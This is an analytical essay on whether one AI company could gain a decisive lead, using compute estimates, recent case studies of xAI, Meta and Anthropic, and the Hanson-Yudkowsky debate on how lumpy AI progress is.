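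A few companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI calculates from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, largely because of the TPU chips it designs itself. But a company's share of chips doesn't show how much computing power it uses to develop AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, while Google and Meta use much of theirs to rank posts and advertisements, and Google also rents chips to other companies.

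Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) has the newest estimates of the computing power used for research, training and serving customers. The last column shows what each project would have needed for a tenfold gain.

| Project | Compute used at end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 17.4 |
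| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 15.8 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 11.9 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 10.0 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 6.2 |

Together the five used about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the world's running compute if the total was 16 million and about half if it was 12 million. OpenAI's share was between 10% and 15%.

To increase its computing power tenfold, OpenAI would have needed more than all the computing power running in the world, and DeepMind would have needed nearly all of it. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, would have needed more than Google owned.

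These figures are a year old, and supply has grown quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which is more compute than OpenAI was using in total nine months earlier. But the leading projects have grown too, so the problem remains that a project already using a tenth of the world's compute would have to take all of it to increase its share tenfold.

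### The largest gains available at once

The quickest way to get a lot more compute is to use chips that are already running. Google, DeepMind's parent company, had about 4 million H100-equivalents running, and giving DeepMind all of them would have multiplied its compute by about 2.5. Meta could have done about the same for its AI lab. Either company would have had to give up other business. For example, about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers, including companies that pay to use Google's models.

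A project can also take compute away from its users. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving customers in 2025, so it could have doubled its research compute by shutting down its products. Hoffman imagined a leading project eventually taking this step. If Google had given every running chip to DeepMind's researchers, they would have had about 4.6 times as much compute as OpenAI's researchers. Google would have lost its AI cloud business and much of what makes its advertising profitable, so this is close to the most that any company could have done without new chips.

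Cloud owners can also affect the race by withdrawing chips from a rival. Google is one of Anthropic's main suppliers. If it had taken back 500,000 H100-equivalents from Anthropic and given them to DeepMind, DeepMind's compute would have risen by only a third, but it would have gone from 1.3 times Anthropic's compute to 3 times. Google would have had to break or buy out its contracts, and it would have lost a large customer.

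Some contracts make such a change easier. In 2026 SpaceX, which has its own AI project, rented its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one to Anthropic. 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁* (2026) that Anthropic is due to pay $3.1 billion a month from December, but that the agreement can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. When Anthropic's executives suggested they would not extend it past the middle of the year, Elon Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the computing power back. A government that pooled several companies' chips could concentrate more computing power than any single owner.

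### How many months is a gain worth?

We can compare a gain in compute with other advantages by converting it to time. If rivals' compute doubles every D months, they need D·log₂(m) months to reach the level of a project whose compute has just grown m-fold. A twofold gain therefore gives a lead of D months, and a tenfold gain gives a lead of about 3.3D months.

The answer depends on which growth rate we use. According to Epoch AI, total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The latest measurement, from October 2026, shows slower growth, with the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubling every nine months since 2024. This covers only new chips, but if sales keep growing at this rate, total capacity will soon grow at the same rate.

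| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time in months | Twofold gain, months | 2.5-fold gain, months | Tenfold gain, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 | 9 | 12 | 30 |
| World's total compute, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 | 7 | 9 | 23 |
| OpenAI's compute, 2024 and 2025 | 4× | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| World's capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6× | 5.4 | 5 | 7 | 18 |

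The last row grows fastest because newer chips are better at running agents than their raw speed suggests. A rival that buys new chips could therefore catch up sooner than a count of H100-equivalents implies, at least in the number of AI researchers it can run.

The closest rivals are now growing faster than the industry, so the lower rows may describe them better. This can't continue for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. They hold about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does, so a given gain in chips would give a longer lead than it does now.

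Rivals also improve their methods while they wait for chips, which shortens the lead. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If all projects share this progress and their chips grow 2.5-fold a year, their effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year, doubling about every four months. Rivals could then match a model trained with ten times their chips in about 14 months instead of 30, and match the 2.5-fold gain from Google's chips in five or six months. This assumes that the leader uses its extra chips only to train a bigger model. If it also uses them to speed up research, the feedback described earlier would add to its lead.

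The formula gives the lead on the day of the gain. That lead shrinks if the leader then buys only as many new chips as each rival. Suppose one project has ten million chips, its rivals have one million each, and the rivals' compute grows 2.5-fold a year. After three years, each rival has 15.6 million chips. The leader has bought the same number of new chips and has 24.6 million, so its tenfold advantage has fallen to 1.6-fold and the rivals are six months behind instead of 30. To keep the full 30-month lead, the leader would have to buy ten times as many chips as each rival every year. After a windfall, the project can do this only if it can turn its better AI into income or persuade investors to keep paying.

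### Why money takes time to become compute

A project that receives money instead of chips has to wait longer for computing power. The Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. At that price, multiplying OpenAI's 2025 compute by ten would cost nearly $800 billion. Epoch AI estimates that all companies worldwide will spend close to $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026. Newer chips are cheaper for the same performance, but a buyer on this scale would still need most of what the industry can make.

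Factories can't quickly make more AI chips. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, so a project that paid only for more processors would have gained little. Memory was still scarce in 2026, so a newcomer with a windfall would have to wait or outbid buyers who already have contracts.

Chips also need buildings with electricity. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson describes the $50 billion building programme Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. They are paying this out in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid about $24 billion by summer 2027, more than a year and a half after the announcement. Another $15.2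 billion went into five data centres with different developers, because sites with permits and a large grid connection are scarce and no single developer had enough of them.

Hutcheson concludes that money is unlikely to be what limits the leading companies in the near term. But The Information, introducing a panel of executives from companies that rent out chips, calls capital the primary bottleneck and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt can cost $50 billion. If capital is the main constraint, a windfall would be more valuable than Hutcheson's example suggests. However, The Information also says that such projects can take years to finance and build, and a windfall would shorten only the financing.

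Installing the chips is now the quickest step. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to get new hardware running in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year.

A project can avoid most of the wait by renting. In late November 2026 an Nvidia H200 rented for $6.53 an hour, or about $57,000 a year, so one year's rent cost more than building the same compute at New Carlisle's price. Over five years, renting would cost nearly six times as much as building, though an owner also pays for electricity and staff. Hoffman's estimate that renting cost ten times as much as owning is too high today, but a project still has to give up most of its windfall to get compute quickly.

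A project that suddenly gains money can rent only the computing power that others have left over. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that AI companies have to reserve capacity before they know how many customers they will have. If they reserve too much, they lose money, and if they reserve too little, their customers run into usage limits and outages. A sudden gain in money therefore helps most when other companies have just overestimated their needs.

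### Who would have to go without?

Factories can't increase output much within months, so any large gain in that time has to come from other users. In the opening example, one project adds nine million chips. With 16 million running in the world, everyone else would go from 15 million to six million, a cut of 60%. The project's rivals would fall further behind if it took the chips from them. If it took them from social networks and smaller companies, its rivals would keep what they had but find it harder to grow.

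Much smaller changes in demand have already affected prices. By May 2026 the hourly price of an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, so the same money bought about 23% less compute. Epoch AI thinks purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. In October the cloud company Nebius raised its prices for four Nvidia models by another 17% to 21%, as Scott (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. Higher prices hurt the buyer that causes them and any rival whose contracts are about to end. Rivals with long contracts are protected for longer. Google's agreement to rent chips from SpaceX, for example, runs until June 2029.

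Ordinary users would also notice if a project took away the chips that serve them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that a shortage will raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper ones. The project's customers would face the same effects, and its income would fall.

In November, rents for Nvidia's B300, one of its newer chips, fell 24% from their October high, according to price indices quoted in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). SpaceX cut its prices for small groups of chips by up to 35%. It also began looking for a new customer to rent about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic was reportedly giving up. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

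This shows that compute can become available quickly, but in small amounts. The 50,000 H200s equal about 3% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Small amounts are also less useful for training a large model, which needs many chips with fast connections between them. According to EconoTimes, Musk said groups of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk sells both, so this is weak evidence about the whole market, but it is consistent with a surplus that would help a small project more than a leading one.

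A very large gain would also be hard to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track large data centres. Suppliers also publish accounts. Anthropic provided almost a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so investors could see the size of the deal. Customers who lost their cloud capacity would complain.

Moving chips within a company is easier to conceal, because outsiders can count Google's chips but can't see what each one is doing. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's compute goes up to 2.55 million H100-equivalents, about 60% above the central estimate. If Google raised DeepMind's compute from the central estimate to the top of this range, outsiders might not notice. Rivals would need about six months to match that gain at the latest doubling time, or about three if their methods also keep improving.

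## What happened when AI companies suddenly gained money, chips or staff?

No AI company has received ten times the resources of all its rivals, but three have grown fast enough to show the effects of smaller gains. Elon Musk's company xAI built one of the world's largest groups of AI chips within two years of its founding. Meta spent heavily on researchers and data centres after its models fell behind. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year. All three reached the front of the field at some point, but none moved far ahead of the others.

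### All the leading projects were growing

A gain counts as sudden in Hoffman's sense only if rivals don't share it, so we have to compare each company's growth with everyone else's. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and the article that introduced it.

| Project | H100-equivalents, December 2024 | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Growth | Share of the five projects' total in 2024 | Share in 2025 |
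|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5× | 26% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8× | 29% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7× | 14% | 19% |
| Meta | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0× | 17% | 16% |
| xAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0× | 14% | 10% |

OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents in December 2023, according to Epoch AI, so its compute nearly quadrupled in the year before the table begins.

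During 2025 the five projects' combined compute grew 4.2-fold. Anthropic's compute grew fastest, but its share of the total rose only from 14% to 19%. That is a 36% increase in share, and the group's combined compute grew by the same percentage in less than three months. xAI's share fell even though its compute tripled.

These estimates are rough. Epoch AI had to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI labs and their other businesses, so the 2024 figures for both could be wrong by nearly a factor of two in either direction. It based Anthropic's 2024 figure on reports of the company's cloud computing spending, but its 2025 figure mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much data-centre capacity Anthropic had. Anthropic's estimated compute grew 5.7-fold, while its yearly spending on computing rose only 2.7-fold, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. Growth late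 in the year and newer chips that cost less for the same performance may explain the difference, but the true increase in compute could also be smaller than estimated.

### xAI gained chips

xAI, which SpaceX has since bought and renamed SpaceXAI, is the clearest case of a company that suddenly gained hardware. In 2024 it trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100 chips rented from Oracle. In September of that year it switched on the first part of Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 chips of the same generation. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had between 20,000 and 60,000 H100-equivalents outside Colossus in late 2024. If it already had them in September, Colossus multiplied its computing power by somewhere between 2.7 and six. xAI added another 100,000 chips by February 2025.

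Colossus may have briefly given xAI an advantage over other companies. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, one of the largest known at the time, had used 16,000 H100s, and Colossus had six times as many. But Meta built its own cluster of 100,000 H100s before the end of 2024, so any lead in the size of a single cluster lasted a few months at most. xAI never led in total computing power. At the end of 2024 it had about as much as Anthropic and half as much as OpenAI.

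The chips helped xAI produce a leading model. Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 after the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, topped several public rankings. About four weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which matched or passed it on most of them.

xAI then fell behind, although its computing power was still growing. It returned to the leading group in August 2026 with Grok 4.6. According to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), this model scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, 23 points more than Grok 4.3. OpenAI's best model also had 61, and Anthropic's had 63. The company with the least compute of the five had therefore drawn level with the company that had the most, at least by the figures for the end of 2025. Kimi K3, from a Chinese company that isn't among the five, was just behind them.

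It's hard to say what caused the recovery, because SpaceXAI gained chips, staff and probably useful data in the same year. By mid-2026 it had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice as many as at the end of 2025. SpaceX also bought Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, and the two teams now develop models together.

The recovery may also have been brief. In late October Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models and Google had the next with 50 points, so SpaceXAI had no model above 50. Some of SpaceXAI's drop in rank may come from the new version's different tests rather than from rivals' progress.

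SpaceX has rented much of its computing power to rivals. Besides renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic, it agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. The two deals cover about 560,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing power as xAI used in total at the end of 2025. Anthropic's initial payments of $15 billion a year were two and a half times what xAI had spent on building Colossus in 2024. SpaceX evidently expected to earn more by renting out these chips than by using them to improve Grok.

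Renting out chips goes further than renting out AI, because it directly gives rivals the resource that was supposed to put the project ahead.

### Meta gained researchers

According to *Paths to singleton*, a project's appeal to top researchers could give it a "durable, substantial early advantage" if good research is hard to buy.

Meta's recent history is a fairly good test of whether money and chips are enough to produce good models, because in early 2025 the company had plenty of both but was having trouble with its models. At the end of 2024, its AI lab probably had more computing power than Anthropic or xAI. It then used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, but never released the model.

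In mid-2025 Meta began trying to buy a better team. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered researchers at other companies enormous pay packages, brought some of them soup in person, and promised the new lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Meta also spent about $15 billion on a deal with the data company Scale AI so that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would come and lead its AI work. At the price of the New Carlisle data centre, the same money would have bought 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than Meta's whole AI lab had at the end of 2024. (The deal also gave Meta a large stake in Scale AI, so this wasn't purely the price of hiring Wang and his colleagues.)

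The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). Its fourth model, released in September, scored 62 on the Intelligence Index. Only two Claude models scored higher, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), although only Meta's partners could then use the version that got this score. The entrepreneur Bill Nguyen told Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, "They caught up way faster than I thought."

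Whether Meta stayed level after that depends on the test. In October it released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, trained in a new data centre with about a gigawatt of power. In Meta's own benchmark results, reported by Fried (2026) in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, they match or beat the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Vals, an independent testing firm, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. But Muse Wonder scored only 44 on the new version of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Muse Wonder Full is stronger and might do better. Users who voted on Arena in November preferred Meta's best model to Anthropic's.

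Meta went from an abandoned model to third place in about 15 months. This is evidence against the idea that money can't buy good research, and some evidence for the other half of Hoffman's idea, that top researchers matter a lot. Meta's share of the five projects' computing power didn't rise during 2025, so the biggest change relative to its rivals was probably in its staff. But the estimates for Meta are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Meta also planned to spend $145 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, so it had a lot of new hardware for the later Muse models.

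The size of Meta's offers suggests that its reputation did make hiring more expensive. Few of its rivals could afford to pay what Meta paid. A project that the same people want to join can hire them for an ordinary high salary and spend the difference on chips. Zuckerberg's promise of compute per researcher also shows that chips help to attract staff, who want to run their experiments. A project that suddenly got ten times as many chips might therefore find hiring much easier, even if it had little prestige before.

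But Meta's money only got it into the leading group. It recruited researchers from the leading projects, and a year later Anthropic and OpenAI still held the top five places on the Intelligence Index. A strong team might still give a project a lead of about a year, since a rich rival seems to need that long to build its own. The Meta case suggests that prestige alone is unlikely to produce a lasting lead, at least while researchers are free to change jobs.

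Hoffman expected prestige to matter less once AIs do most of the research, but companies still pay a great deal for people who are good at choosing what to work on.

### Anthropic gained revenue

xAI and Meta got their money from investors and advertising, and better models came later. At Anthropic, good models came first. Epoch AI thinks it was already the leading seller of AI to businesses in 2025, when it had only about two thirds of OpenAI's computing power.

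Demand for AI that can write code and work as an agent then grew very quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. In a securities filing in November, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

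Of the three cases, Anthropic's gain in money was the most sudden, but its computing power grew more slowly. Its revenue more than tripled in one quarter. In the next quarter, it reportedly increased its spending on computing from about $3 billion to $6 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre Anthropic uses in Indiana grew by about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026, and Colossus 1 provided another 280,000. Together these equal 40% of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic has other suppliers, so its total probably grew by more. Amazon and Google will take several years to deliver all the capacity in their larger agreements with Anthropic.

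Anthropic also had to pay a high price to get chips quickly. It blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. And it can't use all the new chips for research, because it needs many of them to serve paying customers.

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing power during the year. If they did, the ratio of their computing power would barely change, despite Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

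Anthropic has narrowly led the Intelligence Index for much of 2026. It was two points ahead of OpenAI in August and one point ahead in late October, and it still led three weeks later. But its models were already selling well when the money arrived, so we can't credit even this small lead to the extra resources.

The spending commitments could eventually matter more. At the price of the New Carlisle data centre, $895 billion would pay for 18 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as chip makers had sold in total by the end of 2025. This comparison is rough because Anthropic will pay over many years, rents most of its computing power, and will be able to use better chips. The commitments are also a large risk, because Anthropic will owe the money even if its revenue stops growing, whereas a company given the same chips would owe nothing for them.

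### Were these gains large enough to test the argument?

xAI and Meta were both behind when they began spending, so they mostly show how well money works for catching up, which is easier than breaking away. On that question the evidence is fairly good. Both companies joined the leading group within about two years, which makes it harder for anyone else to stay ahead. Only Anthropic was near the front when its large gain arrived.

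None of the companies received its resources at random, either. Meta spent so much because its models were weak, so simply comparing resources with results would underestimate what the money did for Meta. The same comparison would overestimate what the money did for Anthropic, which earned so much because its models were good.

The differences in computing power are also too small for us to learn much about what would happen if one company had ten times as much as the others. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had less than three times as much as xAI. In the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted to test scores, a gap of that size raises a score from 50% to 59%, and Anthropic's gain of 36% relative to the group raises the same score to less than 53%. Better methods can easily make up for that. DeepSeek has stayed fairly close to the leaders with far less compute than any of the five. So we should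 expect companies with such similar resources to change places often.

Public scores might also not show a real lead. Companies decide which models to release and when, so a company that was far ahead internally could look level with its rivals for months.

Even so, the cases count against one version of the argument, in which any project that gets ahead attracts so much money and talent that nobody can catch it. OpenAI was far ahead of its competitors when it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and its lead brought it prestige, customers and investors. By 2026, four other companies had built models that could compete with OpenAI's best.

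### Would a gain work differently after automation?

Someone who accepts all this could still believe that a large gain would be decisive once AI does most of the research. Until now, extra chips have let companies train larger models and run more experiments, but people have still had to decide how to use them. After automation, the chips would also run the AI researchers, so a project with ten times the chips could immediately have ten times as many researchers. Meta's new staff, by contrast, took most of a year to produce their first model.

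The size of the gain matters too. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in the earlier example where a tenfold gain made a project about three times as fast, Anthropic's 36% gain relative to the group would make it only about 17% faster relative to the others. Nothing that happened between 2024 and 2026 tests the effect of a tenfold gain, because no company was that far ahead in compute and AI still couldn't do most research tasks without help.

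This is a good reply, so the three cases should reduce our confidence in a breakaway only a little. They still matter, because some of the delays had nothing to do with who does the research. Even with better AI researchers, a company would need buildings, power and chip deliveries. xAI took about five months to add the second 100,000 chips at Colossus, and another eight to open the first part of its next data centre.

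The recent past may make catching up look too easy in one respect. Anthropic could rent Colossus 1 because SpaceX preferred the income to the chips. If AI researchers became productive enough, the owner of a large data centre might decide that using it for research was worth more than the rent. Even a rival with plenty of money would then struggle to rent computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic would be the most exposed of the five, because they rent nearly all of their computing power.

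If automation does make leads last longer, the effect should start to show as AI takes over more of the work. Grok 4 led for about a month in 2025. Anthropic led in each of the comparisons from August to November 2026, a longer run, but its margin was never more than a few points and showed no clear sign of growing. People were still directing the research in 2026, so models released in 2027 will be a better test.

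## How long could a project keep a discovery to itself?

xAI had to install its chips, Meta's new researchers needed most of a year to release a model, and Anthropic will wait years for some of the computing power it has ordered. A discovery could help much sooner. Suppose a researcher finds a method that gets ten times as much out of every AI chip. The project can use it on all its machines at once, because a second copy of an idea costs nothing. It doesn't have to order hardware or apply for a grid connection, so its rivals get no warning.

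But rivals can easily copy an idea once they learn of it. A project with ten times as many chips as its rivals keeps its advantage even if everybody knows about the chips, but a project with a better method loses its lead once everybody uses that method. The lead from a discovery therefore depends on how large the discovery is and how long it stays secret.

This estimate assumes that projects start level and, as before, that research speed grows with the square root of compute once AI does the research. The tenfold method then makes its owner's research about 3.2 times as fast. If rivals copy the method after four months, the owner has by then made almost 13 months of progress at the old speed. The rivals are nearly nine months of that progress behind, but they now also work 3.2 times as fast, so their lag is less than three months. If the secret lasts a year, the lag is about eight months.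 In this model the lag is always shorter than the time the secret lasts, although each month of it represents more progress than a month did before.

### Large steps or many small ones?

Since late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued about how "lumpy" AI progress is likely to be, meaning how much of it will come in a few large advances.

Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that early humans moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because genetic improvements in one species couldn't spread to the other. In his extreme version of a "local" AI takeoff, improvements also fail to spread because the few leading projects publish little and their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to the others. One project then finds a basic improvement to its algorithms, after which each step of self-improvement leads to more than one further step.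 A rival only seven days behind now faces a huge technological gap.

At the opposite extreme, AIs are similar enough to trade improvements, and an inventor earns more by selling an innovation than by using it alone. Stephen King sells each novel to many readers for the same reason.

Yudkowsky expected something closer to the local version, mainly because he believed that self-improvement has high returns. If a trick led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would happen to find it in the same five seconds, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars. Yudkowsky calls this example too extreme to be plausible, but in slower cases, too, a project has to keep its discovery secret only for as long as it needs to exploit it.

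Hanson thinks such a large discovery is unlikely, because in most fields most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. In a passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson writes that the story of a lone genius and a secret AI "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". In a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he grants that a small, secretive team can sometimes make one product much better. But a nation does so many things that no single invention changes its output much, and it would lose a lot by refusing to share ideas with other nations. Hanson expects human-level AI to resemble a nation, since it would have to do almost every mental task that matters to an economy. Many teams would have to contribute to it, so none would be far ahead.

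In October 2017, Yudkowsky and Hanson were able to test their views against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. The program learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, used four of Google's TPU chips, and became superhuman in three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counts this as evidence against Hanson ("foom" is their word for a sudden, local takeoff). Hanson expected accumulated detail to matter, but DeepMind got a stronger player without using any of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky also notes that DeepMind didn't need components from a large market of suppliers, and that within about two years Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any self-improvement.

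Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change your estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also suggested using citations to test whether machine learning is unusually lumpy. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the results are distributed in nearly the same way in most fields. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson expected that they wouldn't, but admitted that citations might reflect only how an advance ranks within its field, which would hide its true size. One reader also objected that the many small improvements that led to the atomic bomb each added nothing to its yield until, together, they took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

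Later events partly support each of them. The transformer, the basic design of today's language models, improved performance on almost every language task at once, which fits badly with Hanson's comparison to a nation. But Google published it in 2017, and its rivals used it to build their own models. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method too. Even a large discovery doesn't give any project a long lead if the discoverer publishes it, so the size of discoveries alone can't settle the question.

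### Large jumps in other technologies

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), AI Impacts examined 38 trends in the history of technology, such as the height of buildings, the size of ships and the power of explosives, to find out how common large jumps are. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year, and five years after the last record a new machine beat it by 200. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the machine arrived 95 years early.

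Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years' worth of progress, and 15 had one equal to a hundred or more. In 12 trends, a hundred-year jump also broke clearly with what came before. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in sending short messages.

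The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average. Even in this sample, only 14% of total progress came from the large, clear jumps, which broadly supports Hanson. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) concludes that large jumps are more common than Grace had thought. Grace also found that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. If this pattern is real (Grace calls it a quick observation), a project that makes a large discovery may be entering a period of faster progress.

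The study found no jump of ten years' progress in its two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, but it can't rule out much smaller jumps, which could decide a race between AI companies. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, didn't count as a discontinuity because it was "only a few years ahead of the previous trend", according to Grace. The leading AI companies are now at most months apart, so a discovery worth a few years of progress at the current rate would put one of them further ahead than any company has been this decade.

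### What does it cost to make a discovery?

If discoveries needed enormous experiments, only the richest projects could make them or work out a rival's for themselves. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined this by cataloguing 36 methods that Meta and DeepSeek used in the main training stage of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, Barnett went back to the original paper and estimated how many operations its experiments took and how fast the hardware was. Four examples show the range:

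| Method | Purpose | Operations used | Speed of hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into word fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic design of language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a step in the transformer | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 50 |

At full speed, a single H100 could repeat all the transformer paper's experiments in about 11 hours. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 methods with either no more operations than OpenAI used to train its 2019 language model GPT-2, or no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone would probably not slow such discoveries much, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow them in rival states.

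This suggests that a follower with few chips could reinvent a leader's method, or find a better one first. But the experiments are getting larger. Excluding methods that needed negligibly few operations, the number required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical discovery of 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. All the leading companies have hundreds of times that much, but a university may not have enough.

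Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests at large scale, so they understate the resources needed to find a method. The catalogue's thirty-six methods came from many different teams, which fits Hanson's picture of progress, but it doesn't show how much each method improved the models, and one could have contributed more than all the others together. The catalogue also draws on published papers, so it can't include any method that a company has kept secret.

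### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Reasoning models are the best recent example of a large discovery. OpenAI released a preview of the first, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, to train o1 to work through problems at length. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes reasoning as a much larger efficiency gain than most other innovations.

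DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the same delay by comparing scores. A company had first sold access to an equally good model 130 days before R1's release.

Copying was also cheap enough that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's budget. DeepSeek spent about $6 million training an ordinary language model and then $294,000 turning it into R1, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The $6 million doesn't include earlier experiments, and Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's cheapness overstated. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations in all and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

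OpenAI hadn't published its method for training o1, and it showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek says that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. If so, the most useful thing DeepSeek got from OpenAI was probably the knowledge that reasoning models work.

OpenAI probably had o1 working some time before September, which would make its real lead over DeepSeek longer than 130 days, though it's hard to say how much longer. But a richer rival may have needed much less time. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. That is plausible for a company that already had the staff, the chips and a good model to start from.

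### How discoveries spread

A discovery is easier to match once others know it is possible. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched once somebody had broken it. A small team of academics who knew only the outline of the design of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 built a close imitation within seven months. Their program scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The outline was enough to get most of the way, but the details DeepMind had kept back still gave it an advantage.

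Publication also reveals the details of a discovery. When DeepSeek described R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, it "basically showed its hand", the peer reviewer Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). Publishing can bring a company prestige and help it recruit, but the company can stop publishing whenever it likes. Publication also helps rich projects as much as poor ones, because everybody can read the same papers.

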